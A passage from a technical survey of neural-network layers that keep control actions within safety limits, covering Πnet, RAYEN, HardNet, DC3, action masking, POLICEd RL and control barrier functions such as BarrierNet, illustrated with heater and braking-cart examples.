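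Unrolled gradients can also be badly wrong when the solution is fairly good. Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, found that with a large step size the derivative eventually converges quickly, but may first go through a very long phase without improving. A smaller step size avoids this phase but slows convergence. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, explain the effect with a bound on the derivative's error. If each step multiplies the solver's error by at most $\rho<1$, one term of the bound after $k$ steps is proportional to $k\rho^{k-1}$. For $\rho=0.9$, this term nearly quadruples between the first step and the tenth and takes about 35 steps to fall below where it started. By the tenth step, the solution's error is at most about a third of its initial value. The early iterations cause most of the derivative's error, so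 Mehmood and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the differentiation, which also saves memory.

The formula for implicit differentiation holds at the exact solution, but the solver returns only an approximate one, so the gradient is approximate too. Unrolling gives the exact gradient of the output the solver returned, which may make it the better choice for a layer that will only ever run a few iterations. When the solver gets close to the solution, implicit differentiation is usually more accurate and takes less computation.

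### Πnet: two easy sets in place of a hard one

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) is a layer that exploits the simple structure of a projection, which general-purpose layers don't. It handles convex sets, including those with curved boundaries, and computes gradients by implicit differentiation.

First, Πnet splits the feasible set into two sets that are each easy to project onto. For the heaters, it adds a variable $w$ for the total setting, so each candidate is a point $(u_1,u_2,w)$. One set, $\mathcal A$, is the plane $w=u_1+u_2$, and projecting onto it takes a matrix multiplication. The other set, $\mathcal K$, contains all points with $w\le3$, and projecting onto it replaces any larger $w$ with 3. A point in both sets satisfies the original limit. In general, Πnet adds a variable for each linear inequality and puts the equality constraints into $\mathcal A$.

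Next, it runs the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, a standard method for combining two such sets. The algorithm keeps a running point $s$ and repeats three updates:

$$\begin{aligned}
z&\leftarrow \text{projection of } s \text{ onto } \mathcal A,\\
t&\leftarrow\left(\frac{2z_u-s_u+2\sigma\hat u}{1+2\sigma},\ \min(3,\ 2z_w-s_w)\right),\\
s&\leftarrow s+\omega\,(t-z).
\end{aligned}$$

The subscripts $u$ and $w$ denote the action and the added variable, and $\sigma$ and $\omega$ are tuning constants. The second update enforces the limit on $w$ and moves the action toward the proposal. The third shifts $s$ by the remaining difference between $t$ and $z$, until the two match.

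With $\sigma=0.5$, $\omega=1$ and a start at $(3,2,5)$, the action part of $z$ is $(3,2)$, $(2.33,1.33)$, $(2.11,1.11)$ and $(2.04,1.04)$ after the first four iterations. Its distance from the true projection, $(2,1)$, shrinks to a third at each iteration. The settings still add up to 3.07 after the fourth, slightly over the limit, because only the constraints in $\mathcal A$ hold exactly before the algorithm converges.

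The backward pass uses the fact that $s$ stops changing at convergence. If $\Phi$ stands for one full iteration, then $s=\Phi(s,\hat u)$, and differentiating both sides gives

$$\left(I-\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial s}\right)ds=\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial\hat u}\,d\hat u.$$

For the heaters, this gives the same Jacobian as the KKT equations. Πnet solves the transposed system with an iterative method that never builds the matrix. Each step takes about as much computation as one forward iteration, and the default limit is 25 steps.

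The units of the constraints matter here too, but they affect the layer's speed, not which limit it corrects. Πnet therefore rescales the rows and columns of the constraint matrix first. On a large benchmark, automatic tuning chose 350 forward iterations without this rescaling and 50 with it.

### How fast and how good

Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on families of random optimization problems. Problems in a family differ only in the right-hand sides of their equality constraints. A network takes these values as input and outputs a candidate solution, which Πnet then projects. Training minimizes the problem's own objective over about 8,000 examples. The small problems have 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and the large ones have ten times as many of each.

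The comparison included the conventional solvers IPOPT, for the nonconvex objectives, and OSQP, for the convex ones, both of which solve each problem from scratch. It also included JAXopt, a GPU version of OSQP used as the projection layer, and DC3, an older method that corrects the network's output in a few steps. The table gives median times in seconds.

| Method | Large nonconvex, one problem | Large nonconvex, 1,024 problems | Small convex, one problem | Small convex, 1,024 problems |
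|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | 10.2 | 10,720 | 0.0019 | 1.94 |
| JAXopt layer | 0.058 | 19.4 | 0.014 | 0.16 |
| DC3 | 0.0016 | 0.025 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Πnet | 0.0063 | 0.28 | 0.0055 | 0.013 |

DC3 was the fastest on the large nonconvex problems, but its constraint violations were too large and its objective values too poor for practical use. Πnet stayed well within the study's thresholds, which allowed a constraint violation of 0.001 and an objective 5% worse than the solver's. On the small nonconvex problems, its objective was about 0.2% worse than the solver's after 8 seconds of training and 0.07% worse after 50 seconds. The layer of Agrawal and colleagues reached about the same quality as Πnet when both trained for 25 passes through the data, but its training took roughly 10 minutes, compared with 4 seconds for Πnet on a GPU and 28 seconds on a CPU.

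Πnet's large speedup over IPOPT doesn't carry over to a safety layer on a robot, which solves one small convex problem per control cycle. On a single problem of that kind, OSQP was about three times faster than Πnet. When OSQP could reuse calculations from one problem to the next, it was about nine times faster, taking 0.6 milliseconds. Πnet's advantage for control is mainly in training, which needs thousands of projections and can run them in parallel.

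Grontas and colleagues also used penalties to train a network on the small nonconvex problems, and added the projection only after training. Its objective was 2.2% worse than the solver's, about ten times the gap for the network trained with the layer for the same time, and training it longer didn't help. They explain this with a one-dimensional example in which the best unconstrained answer is $x+2$ and the constraint is $y\le x$. Projecting the unconstrained answer gives $x$, but the best permitted answer is $x-2$, which a network trained with the layer can learn to output.

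Πnet works only with convex sets, which excludes many safety limits. In a demonstration, it planned routes for up to 15 vehicles, with hard limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. The constraints did not include avoiding collisions between vehicles, because the set of collision-free routes isn't convex.

### Who chooses the limit

The differentiated KKT equations also give derivatives with respect to the limit. Raising the heaters' limit from 3 to 3.2 moves the output from $(2,1)$ to $(2.1,1.1)$, so each setting rises by half the change in the limit. If the limit is a trainable weight and the loss falls as the room gets warmer, gradient descent will raise the limit. The output will still satisfy the layer's limit, but that limit will no longer be the one the engineer wanted.

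Amos and Kolter made the constraints in their Sudoku network trainable. The network began with an arbitrary constraint matrix $A$, and during training its outputs satisfied whatever equations it had learned so far.

To enforce a limit chosen in advance, the designer has to fix the feasible set and let training change only the objective or the proposal. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, a controller's action must have length at most 1. The layer picks the allowed action that minimizes a quadratic function, and training adjusts only that function's coefficients. This lowered the average cost by about 40% from a starting point designed without regard to the limit, and every action along the way was within the limit. In their software, a limit stays fixed if it is entered as a constant but can receive gradients if it is passed in as a parameter. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues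 estimates its limits from data before the policy starts training, so training for reward can't loosen them.

Some policies put a whole planning problem inside the layer. In *DiffOP* (Bian, Feng and Shi, 2024), the policy plans several steps ahead by minimizing a learned cost under a learned model of the system, subject to constraints supplied by the designer. Implicit differentiation gives the gradient of the planned actions with respect to the parameters of the learned cost and model, and reinforcement learning adjusts these parameters to lower the cost measured in the environment. In a simulated power network, the policy kept reactive power within fixed limits while restoring the voltage, at a slightly lower cost than the best specialized method. Enforcing these limits didn't depend on the learned model, because the reactive power at each step is the previous value plus the action. If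 a constraint applies to a quantity that the learned model predicts, the plan guarantees only that the prediction satisfies it. DiffOP also adds random noise to the solved action during training, which can push it slightly over a limit. Bian and colleagues prove that training converges if small changes in the learned parameters have a bounded effect on the solution, but they establish this condition only for problems without constraints. With inequality constraints, a small change can abruptly alter which limits are active, and they leave a proof for that case to future work.

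## Constraint layers that avoid solving a projection

A layer can keep actions inside the feasible set without finding the closest feasible action, which often allows a short formula to replace a solver. Some projections also have short formulas. In *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026) compute a robot's set of permitted actions from the live state of its controller and project onto that set without a solver.

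The two heaters can serve as the example again, now with the added requirement that neither setting is negative. The feasible set is then a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$:

$$u_1\ge0,\qquad u_2\ge0,\qquad u_1+u_2\le3.$$

If the policy proposes $(3,1)$, the total is 1 too high. Projection lowers both settings equally and returns $(2.5,0.5)$.

### Squashing functions

If each component of the action has its own fixed range, the feasible set is a box and a squashing function is enough. The sigmoid $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $l+(h-l)\,\sigma(x)$ always lies between $l$ and $h$. This takes almost no computation, but it can't handle limits that link several components. Squashing each heater's value into the range from 0 to 3 would allow a total of almost 6. A range from 0 to 1.5 would keep the total below 3 but rule out the feasible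 action $(2,1)$.

The softmax function works for the triangle. It turns three numbers into positive weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to 1. The action $(3w_1,3w_2)$ is then a weighted average of the three corners, so it is always inside the triangle. The same construction works for any bounded set with flat sides, but such sets can have a huge number of corners. *RAYEN* (Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues, 2023) tests a version of it on a path-planning problem with 16 variables and 168 linear inequalities. The network needed 1.87 million parameters, compared with 9,482 for the layer the paper proposes.

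### Scaling toward an interior point

RAYEN starts from a fixed point $z_0$ inside the feasible set. The network outputs a step $v$ from that point, and the layer shortens the step if it would leave the set. If the limits are $a_i^\top u\le b_i$, the layer returns $z_0+\alpha v$ with

$$\alpha=\min\left(1,\ \min_{i:\,a_i^\top v>0}\frac{b_i-a_i^\top z_0}{a_i^\top v}\right).$$

With the center at $z_0=(1,1)$, the proposal $(3,1)$ gives the step $(2,0)$, which moves toward only one constraint, the limit on the total. The center's total is 1 below that limit and the full step would raise the total by 2, so $\alpha=1/2$ and the layer returns $(2,1)$. This point is 1 unit from the proposal, while the projection is about 0.7 units away. The output also depends on the center. With the center at $(0.5,0.5)$, the layer would return roughly $(2.17,0.83)$ for the same proposal.

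The method also works for several kinds of curved convex limit. For a quadratic limit, it finds where the step crosses the boundary by solving a quadratic equation in one unknown. Every output is in the set whatever the weights, and the layer can produce any point in the set. Enforcing 1,000 quadratic limits on 1,000 variables adds less than 8 milliseconds. On a path-planning problem with both flat and curved limits, a network with RAYEN took 5 microseconds per input, compared with 10 milliseconds for one that projected using Agrawal and colleagues' software.

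Tordesillas and colleagues also ran the layer 400 times a second on a real four-legged robot. The layer limited the torque of each joint, the total current drawn by each leg, the total current drawn by the whole robot, and a measure of motor heating. Clipping each torque separately can't enforce the last three. The walking policy broke all four kinds of limit without the layer and none with it.

The main restriction is that the layer needs a center strictly inside the set. If the heaters' limit fell from 3 to 1.5, $(1,1)$ would violate it and the layer would need a new center. When the limits change with every input but a known action always satisfies them, RAYEN can use that action as the center. Otherwise, it has to find a center by solving an optimization problem, which requires much of the computation RAYEN was meant to avoid.

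RAYEN sends $(7,1)$ to $(2,1)$ as well, so it has the same kind of action aliasing as a projection. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, remove the aliasing with an extra factor. If $q(\hat u)$ is the result of ordinary radial scaling, their layer returns

$$p(\hat u)=z_0+r\big(\|\hat u-z_0\|^2\big)\,\big(q(\hat u)-z_0\big),$$

where $r$ rises toward 1 without reaching it. With $r(\rho)=0.1+0.9\rho/(\rho+1)$, the proposal $(3,1)$ becomes $(1.82,1)$ and $(7,1)$ becomes $(1.98,1)$. Different proposals always give different actions, all strictly inside the set. The layer has a closed formula for balls and flat-sided sets, and needs a one-dimensional search for other convex sets.

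The extra factor also moves actions that were already permitted. It turns $(1.5,1)$ into $(1.14,1)$, so adding the layer to a finished policy would spoil it, and the policy has to train with the layer in place. The output never reaches an action on the boundary, such as $(2,1)$, but only approaches it as the proposal moves to infinity. The gradient shrinks along the way. At $(3,1)$, a small increase in the first proposed setting raises the output by about 14% of that increase, and at $(7,1)$ by less than 1%.

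### Correcting linear limits that change with the state

The layer of Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, needs no interior point. It enforces limits of the form $b^l(s)\le A(s)u\le b^h(s)$, whose coefficients can differ from state to state. Leaving out the dependence on $s$, the correction is

$$u=\hat u+A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}\big[\max(0,\,b^l-A\hat u)-\max(0,\,A\hat u-b^h)\big].$$

Each row of $A$ defines one limited quantity. The formula moves any quantity that the proposal puts out of range exactly to the nearer bound and leaves those already in range unchanged, so enforcing one limit can't break another. With the limits $u_1+u_2\le3$ and $u_2\ge1.5$, the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues broke the second limit by enforcing the first. HardNet holds $u_2$ at 2 and corrects $(3,2)$ to $(1,2)$, which meets both limits but isn't the closest permitted action.

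The formula works only if no row of $A$ is a combination of the others, so there can't be more rows than action components. The triangle has three rows and two components, so HardNet's formula doesn't apply to it. Dropping $u_1\ge0$ would make the formula usable, but it would then correct $(1,4)$ to $(-1,4)$, which violates the dropped constraint. Min and Azizan suggest a convex solver for such cases. The formula is fast where it applies. In a simulation of a vehicle avoiding two obstacles, it raised the network's computing time on the test set from 0.2 to 2.7 milliseconds.

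### Solving the equalities and repairing the inequalities

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) accepts nonconvex constraints, including equations, but it only reduces violations of the inequalities. It has two steps, completion and correction.

In completion, the network outputs some of the variables and the layer solves the equality constraints for the rest. If the heaters' total had to equal exactly 3, the network would output $u_1$ and the layer would set $u_2=3-u_1$. For nonlinear equations, the layer can use Newton's method, with implicit differentiation for the gradients. The designer chooses which variables the network outputs, but Min and Azizan point out that sometimes no single choice works for every input. For example, the equation $s\,u_1+(s-1)\,u_2=1$ fixes $u_2$ when $s=0$ and $u_1$ when $s=1$, so the network can't freely choose the same variable for every $s$.

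During correction, the layer takes gradient steps to reduce the squared violation of the inequalities while keeping the equalities satisfied. For the triangle and the proposal $(3,1)$, a step of size $\gamma$ multiplies the violation by $1-4\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.1$, the total is 0.08 too high after five steps and 0.006 too high after ten. With $\gamma=1$, the first step overshoots to $(1,-1)$, which violates a different limit.

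Donti and colleagues guarantee convergence only for linear constraints, and only if the correction continues indefinitely. In their experiments, they stopped it after ten steps, or after five when scheduling generators on a 57-node power grid. On the grid problem, DC3 was about ten times faster than a conventional solver. In 3 of 100 test cases, its solution cost less than the true optimum, which is possible only if it violated a constraint.

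A few correction steps can repair only a small violation, so DC3 uses a penalty during training to teach the network to produce nearly feasible outputs. This makes compliance depend on the training data again. In a test by Tordesillas and colleagues with a penalty weight of 1,000, the mean squared distance from the feasible set was 0.0015 on inputs like those in training and 506 on inputs from a different range. The correction diverged on 5.3% of samples.

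### Mapping and masking

All these layers need the constraints as formulas. Sometimes the designer has only a program that checks whether a given action is permitted. In *action mapping*, which Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) develop in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, such a program is enough. They first train a network that takes the state and a *latent action* $z$, a point in a box, and outputs an action. The training aims to spread the outputs evenly over the permitted actions. Reinforcement learning then trains a second network to choose $z$. For the triangle, an ideal map would be

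$$u=\big(3\sqrt{z_1}\,(1-z_2),\ 3\sqrt{z_1}\,z_2\big),\qquad 0\le z_1,z_2\le1.$$

A trained network only approximates such a map, and Theile and colleagues say it provides no strict guarantee. If the feasible set is in separate pieces, an ordinary continuous network can't represent a perfect map. For example, if one value of $z$ steers a robot left of a pillar and another steers it right, some value in between steers it straight at the pillar. In a simulated aircraft task with such a gap, the trained map produced few actions in the gap. The policy can also switch easily between the two sides, because they are close together in the latent box.

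On a simulated robot arm, Theile and colleagues also checked each output and replaced any forbidden action with standing still. This eliminated violations because standing still was always safe for the arm, but an aircraft has no such fallback.

A policy that chooses from a finite list of actions needs no mapping. *Action masking* checks every action, sets the probabilities of the forbidden ones to zero and rescales the rest. With whole-number settings from 0 to 3, the heaters have 16 combinations, of which 10 are permitted. Masking is as exact as the check, but there can be too many actions to check, since a six-joint arm with ten settings per joint has a million combinations. Theile and colleagues cite a continuous version by Stolz and colleagues, which assumes the feasible set is a known convex polytope.

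The table compares the methods, using the triangle with center $(1,1)$ and the settings above.

| Method | Feasible sets | Result for (3, 1) | Output always permitted? | Work per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Convex | (2.5, 0.5) | Yes, within solver tolerance | Usually a solver |
| Sigmoid or softmax | Boxes, or few corners | No fixed rule | Yes | Almost none |
| RAYEN | Convex, known interior point | (2, 1) | Yes | Short formula |
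| Soft-radial projection | Convex, known interior point | (1.82, 1) | Yes | Short formula or 1-D search |
| HardNet | Independent linear limits | Does not apply | Yes | Short formula |
| DC3 | Differentiable constraints, even nonconvex | (2.54, 0.54) after five steps | **No** | Several gradient steps |
| Action mapping | Any set with a check | Depends on training | **No** | A second network |
| Action masking | Finite lists | Does not apply | Yes, if the check is right | One check per listed action |

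### What the network can represent and what it learns

A layer that always returned $(1,1)$ would satisfy the heaters' limits but be useless. Universal approximation theorems show that a layer avoids this problem. The classical theorem is that a large enough plain network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs to any accuracy. Min and Azizan prove the constrained version for HardNet, which is that a network with the layer can approximate any target policy that meets the limits in every state to any accuracy.

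Their proof relies on the layer leaving the target policy unchanged, since that policy's actions are already permitted, and increasing the distance between any two actions by at most a factor $K$. If a plain network is within $\varepsilon/K$ of the target, the corrected network is therefore within $\varepsilon$. For projection onto a convex set, $K=1$. Soft-radial projection changes permitted actions, so Schneider and Kuhn instead shift the target slightly into the interior, find the proposals that the layer would map to the shifted target, and approximate those proposals with a plain network.

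These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Suppose the best action is $(1.5,1)$, the loss is the squared distance to it, and the policy currently proposes $(3,1)$. Projection and RAYEN both leave $(1.5,1)$ unchanged, so proposing it would give zero loss. But while the proposal is outside the triangle, a small change in it can only move the output along the edge. With small steps, gradient descent on the proposal moves the output to $(1.75,1.25)$, the best point on that edge, and stops there. Soft-radial projection doesn't get stuck this way, because some small change in the proposal always moves the output inward.

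A real network shares its weights across many states, so training on other states may free it. Still, Tordesillas and colleagues found that gradients alone had a large effect. They trained two networks with the same architecture and the same RAYEN layer, but computed one network's gradients as if the layer weren't there. Both networks could represent the same functions, and neither violated a constraint. The network with correct gradients ended 1.4% above the optimal cost, and the other ended 147% above it.

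In another of their tests, a network trained through exact projection ended at almost 12 times the optimal cost. This result probably doesn't hold for projection in general, since Πnet nearly matched a conventional solver on different problems.

### Checking the corners of a buffer

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) constrains the shape of the policy near the forbidden states instead of correcting actions. Checking a few points is then enough to prove the policy safe. The state must satisfy $c^\top s\le d$, and the region where $c^\top s$ is between $d-r$ and $d$ serves as a buffer. If $c^\top s$ never increases inside the buffer, no trajectory can cross it.

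Bouvier and colleagues make the policy affine throughout the buffer. An affine function on a flat-sided region is largest at a corner, so they can check the corners instead of the buffer's infinitely many states. A network with the ReLU activation, $\max(0,x)$, is already piecewise affine, and an earlier algorithm, POLICE, adds an offset to each layer so that the whole buffer falls within one piece. After training, the offsets become part of the ordinary weights, so the policy takes no extra time to run.

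The machine's dynamics needn't be affine. Let $\varepsilon$ bound the error of an affine approximation to the rate of change of $c^\top s$ in the buffer. The policy has to make the true rate at most $-2\varepsilon$ at every corner. The approximation is then at most $-\varepsilon$ at the corners and, because it is affine, everywhere in the buffer. The true rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the approximation, so it is never positive there.

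In the simplest example, a point in a unit square moves at most 0.1 in each direction per step and must not cross a horizontal line from below. The buffer is a strip of height 0.1 under the line, which is just tall enough that the point can't jump over it. The dynamics are linear, so $\varepsilon=0$, and the policy only has to avoid upward moves at the strip's four corners.

Unlike a constraint layer, this method guarantees nothing until the trained policy meets the condition at every corner. This took 1,180 episodes on a simulated pendulum, where an ordinary policy trained with the same penalties never met the condition throughout the buffer. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and a large enough $\varepsilon$, which Bouvier and colleagues estimate from samples. The number of corners in a box-shaped buffer doubles with each additional state variable.

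The action must also affect the rate of change of $c^\top s$ directly. The cart from the first section doesn't meet this condition, since braking changes its speed directly but its distance from the wall only through that speed. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) extends the buffer to include speed, with a maximum approach speed that falls linearly to zero at the limit. For a cart that arrives at 4 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², this buffer has to start at least 8 m from the wall, twice the stopping distance. A linear speed limit requires the hardest braking at the start, when the cart is fastest, and leaves most of the brake's force unused near the wall.

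## Control barrier functions: turning a limit on states into a limit on actions

Every layer described so far requires a known set of permitted actions. For the cart rolling toward a wall, this set isn't obvious because the limit applies to the distance $d$, while the action is the acceleration. A control barrier function (CBF) converts the limit on the state into a limit on the action through a condition on how fast the function's value may fall. A projection or another constraint layer can then enforce the limit on the action.

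### The barrier condition

Control engineers usually write $x$ for the state and assume that it changes according to

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the state's rate of change when the action is zero, and $g(x)$ is how much each unit of action adds to that rate. For the cart, $x=(d,v)$, $f(x)=(-v,0)$ and $g(x)=(0,1)$.

The designer picks a smooth function $h(x)$ that is nonnegative in the safe states and negative elsewhere. It is a control barrier function if in every state some available action satisfies

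$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h)=ph$ with a positive constant $p$, the *gain*. So $h$ may fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero. If the policy could set the cart's speed directly, then with $h=d$ the condition would be $v\le pd$. With $p=1$, the cart could approach at 5 m/s from 5 m away and at 1 m/s from 1 m away.

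An action that meets the condition at every moment gives *forward invariance*, meaning that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. For a constant gain, the proof starts by differentiating $e^{pt}h$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{pt}h\right)=e^{pt}\left(\dot h+ph\right)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The barrier condition makes the bracket nonnegative, so $e^{pt}h$ never decreases. Therefore $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-pt}$, and $h$ stays nonnegative if $h(0)$ is nonnegative. For other choices of $\alpha$, we only need to check the boundary of the safe set, where $h=0$. The condition there becomes $\dot h\ge0$, so $h$ can't become negative. This is Nagumo's theorem from the 1940s, the starting point of the survey *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019). The theorem requires the gradient of $h$ to be nonzero on the boundary.

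An older version of the condition required $\dot h\ge0$ everywhere, not just on the boundary. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) points out that this makes every smaller set of the form $h\ge c$ invariant too. A cart 5 m from the wall could then never come closer than 5 m. The newer condition avoids this, and Ames and colleagues prove that it rules out very little. If the safe set is closed and bounded and at least one controller keeps the system inside it, then $h$ satisfies the condition for some $\alpha$. The condition also helps after a disturbance has pushed the system out of the safe set. Where $h$ is negative, $-\alpha(h)$ is positive, so $h$ has to rise and the violation shrinks toward zero, although it may never reach zero.

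By the chain rule, the condition is

$$\nabla h(x)^\top f(x)+\nabla h(x)^\top g(x)\,u\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Once the state is known, only $u$ is unknown, so this is a linear inequality in the action, however complicated $f$, $g$ and $h$ are. A QP can therefore find the closest action that satisfies it. With only one such inequality and no other limit on the action, the solution is the one-multiplier formula from the safety layer by Dalal and colleagues, except that the coefficients come from a model of the machine instead of from data.

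The proof assumes that the condition is met at every moment, but a digital controller keeps each action fixed for a time step. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) derive stricter conditions that cover the time between updates.

### Relative degree and the cart

The cart's policy sets the acceleration, not the speed. With $h=d$, we get $\dot h=-v$, which doesn't contain $u$, so the barrier condition doesn't constrain the action. Differentiating again gives $\ddot h=-u$. The *relative degree* of the constraint is the number of times $h$ must be differentiated before the action appears, which is 2 here. Limits on position usually have relative degree 2 when the action is a force or an acceleration.

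Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, handle this by applying the barrier condition repeatedly. For the cart, they would define

$$\psi_0=d,\qquad \psi_1=\dot\psi_0+p_1\psi_0=p_1d-v,\qquad \psi_2=\dot\psi_1+p_2\psi_1 .$$

Substituting $\dot d=-v$ and $\dot v=u$ gives $\psi_2=-u-(p_1+p_2)v+p_1p_2d$. The controller enforces $\psi_2\ge0$, which is

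$$u\ \le\ p_1p_2\,d-(p_1+p_2)\,v .$$

If $\psi_2\ge0$ at every moment, then $\dot\psi_1\ge-p_2\psi_1$, so $\psi_1$ stays nonnegative if it starts that way. That means $\dot d\ge-p_1d$, so $d$ stays nonnegative too. This proves that the cart stays safe, provided it starts with both $d\ge0$ and $v\le p_1d$. A function is a *high-order control barrier function* if this construction works for it and some available action always satisfies $\psi_2\ge0$.

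With both gains equal to 1, the limit is $u\le d-2v$. At a distance of 10 m and a speed of 4 m/s, the cart may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 6 m and the same speed, the limit is −2 m/s², which is full braking. At 5 m it would be −3 m/s², which the brake can't deliver, although full braking would still stop the cart in 4 m.

The gains determine how early the cart brakes. Suppose the policy always proposes coasting, the cart arrives at $v_0=4$ m/s, and both gains equal $p$. The limit begins to require braking at a distance of $2v_0/p$. From there the cart follows $u=p^2d-2pv$ exactly, where $v$ is its current speed. Solving this equation gives a peak deceleration of $pv_0/e$, where $e\approx2.718$.

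| Gain | Braking starts | Hardest braking | Time from 16 m to 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 m from the wall | 0.74 m/s² | 13.0 s |
| 1 | 8 m | 1.47 m/s² | 7.7 s |
| 2 | 4 m | 2.94 m/s² (too hard for the brake) | 5.5 s with a stronger brake |

With a low gain, the cart slows down early and moves slowly. Raising the gain lets it keep its speed for longer but requires harder braking later, and above about 1.36 the brake is too weak to stop the cart in time.

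The shape of $\alpha$ also affects how early the barrier restricts the system and how closely the system approaches the limit. Xiao and Belta simulated a car that starts 100 m behind a slower one and must stay at least 10 m away. With a square root in the second step and a gain of 1, the barrier restricted the car from the start, and it never reached its desired speed. Doubling the gain fixed this. After 20 seconds, the car with linear functions was within a millimeter of the minimum gap, while the car with quadratic functions was still 13 m farther back.

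Some limits on position require only one derivative. Cruise-control designs often include the speed $v$ in $h$, for example $h=D-\tau v$, where $D$ is the distance to the car ahead and $\tau$ is a minimum time gap, so the acceleration appears in the first derivative. Barriers can also encode limits that apply only at one moment. Ames and colleagues describe a simulation in which a two-legged robot has to land each step on a stepping stone. The controller keeps the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, so that the foot can land only on the stone.

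The designer still has to find a barrier function that works. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which no candidate can both keep the output within the desired margin and meet the definition of a high-order control barrier function.

### BarrierNet: gains that depend on what the system observes

A designer who fixes the gains in advance has to accept either slow approaches everywhere or hard braking everywhere. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, let a neural network choose the gains from its current observations $z$, such as the position and speed of an obstacle. The layer outputs

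$$u^*=\arg\min_u\ \tfrac12u^\top H(z)u+F(z)^\top u$$

subject to the barrier conditions with gains $p_i(z)>0$ and to fixed bounds on the action. The earlier layers of the network compute $H$, $F$ and the gains. With a suitable $H$ and $F$, the layer is a projection.

Gradients are computed through the QP with the method Amos and Kolter used for OptNet. The gains appear in the right-hand side of the inequality, so training them uses the derivative of the solution with respect to the limit. For the cart at 6 m and 4 m/s, raising both gains from 1 to 1.1 moves the limit from −2 to about −1.5. If the recorded driver braked more gently than the layer did, gradient descent will raise the gains.

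Raising the gains loosens only the limit on the action. The limit on the state stays fixed. When one derivative is enough, the invariance proof works for a changing gain, with $pt$ replaced by the accumulated gain:

$$h(t)\ \ge\ h(0)\,\exp\left(-\int_0^t p(z(\tau))\,d\tau\right).$$

The right-hand side is never negative for any positive values the network outputs, as long as the integral is finite. Training can therefore change how fast the machine approaches the boundary, but can't make it cross. Learning the gains also removes most of the restrictions that fixed gains place on safe motion, because any motion that keeps $h$ above zero satisfies the condition for some large enough gain.

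With two derivatives, the guarantee needs more. The definition of $\psi_1$ contains $p_1$, so the rate of change of $p_1$ enters the limit:

$$u\ \le\ (p_1p_2+\dot p_1)\,d-(p_1+p_2)\,v .$$

Xiao and colleagues prove safety for gains that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning they can't change arbitrarily fast as the observations change. A sigmoid output achieves this. But in both of their navigation experiments they set $\dot p_1$ to zero, reasoning that the controller works in discrete steps. For the cart at 10 m and 4 m/s, with both gains at 1 and $p_1$ falling by 0.5 per second, the correct limit is −3, while the simplified formula gives 2. The proof also requires $v\le p_1d$ at the start, so the network's first value of $p_1$ must be at least 0.4 in this example.

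The first experiment simulated two lanes of traffic that merge. Each car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. The networks learned to imitate an optimal controller that minimized a combination of travel time and energy. That controller needed 30 seconds of computation, while BarrierNet needed less than 0.01 seconds. The researchers trained ten BarrierNet models and ten ordinary networks. The ordinary networks differed from one another, and some broke the limit. The BarrierNet models agreed closely, but their time gap also dipped slightly below 1.8 seconds. This happened because the optimal controller drives exactly on the limit after about six seconds, and a car imitating it can cross the limit between control updates. When the networks imitated a more cautious controller that never reached the limit, all ten BarrierNet models stayed safe, but ordinary networks could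 still break the limit.

In the second experiment, a wheeled robot had to drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 6 m. The training data were 100 trajectories to different destinations, produced by a conventional barrier controller. With an ordinary network, the robot hit the obstacle. With a network followed by a barrier QP with fixed gains, it avoided the obstacle but took a wide detour, and the controls changed abruptly. With BarrierNet, it stayed close to the trajectory being imitated. The researchers then enlarged the obstacle without retraining. Both networks with a QP adjusted the robot's path, because the radius appears in the constraint. The ordinary network produced the same path, and the robot collided. A third experiment, with a three-dimensional obstacle shaped like a rounded cube, gave similar results, although BarrierNet imitated the controls less accurately.

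These experiments are good evidence that trainable gains reduce unnecessary detours. They are weaker evidence about safety in difficult conditions, because the simulator and the barrier used the same dynamics and the network received exact positions.

A real car has to estimate its position from sensors. In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a BarrierNet at the end of a network that takes camera images and outputs acceleration and steering rate. They trained intermediate layers to predict the positions of the car and the obstacles, and deeper layers to predict speed and steering angle. After training in simulation, the system drove a full-size car, following its lane and avoiding parked vehicles and virtual ones. The barrier conditions used the network's own estimates of the state, so the protection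 they gave depended on how accurate those estimates were.

### Other layers for the same limit

Several barrier conditions and bounds on the action together define a flat-sided set, so a layer can enforce them without projection. In *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) scale the network's output around an interior point, much as RAYEN does. At each step, they solve a linear program to find this point, which is the center of the largest ball that fits in the set.

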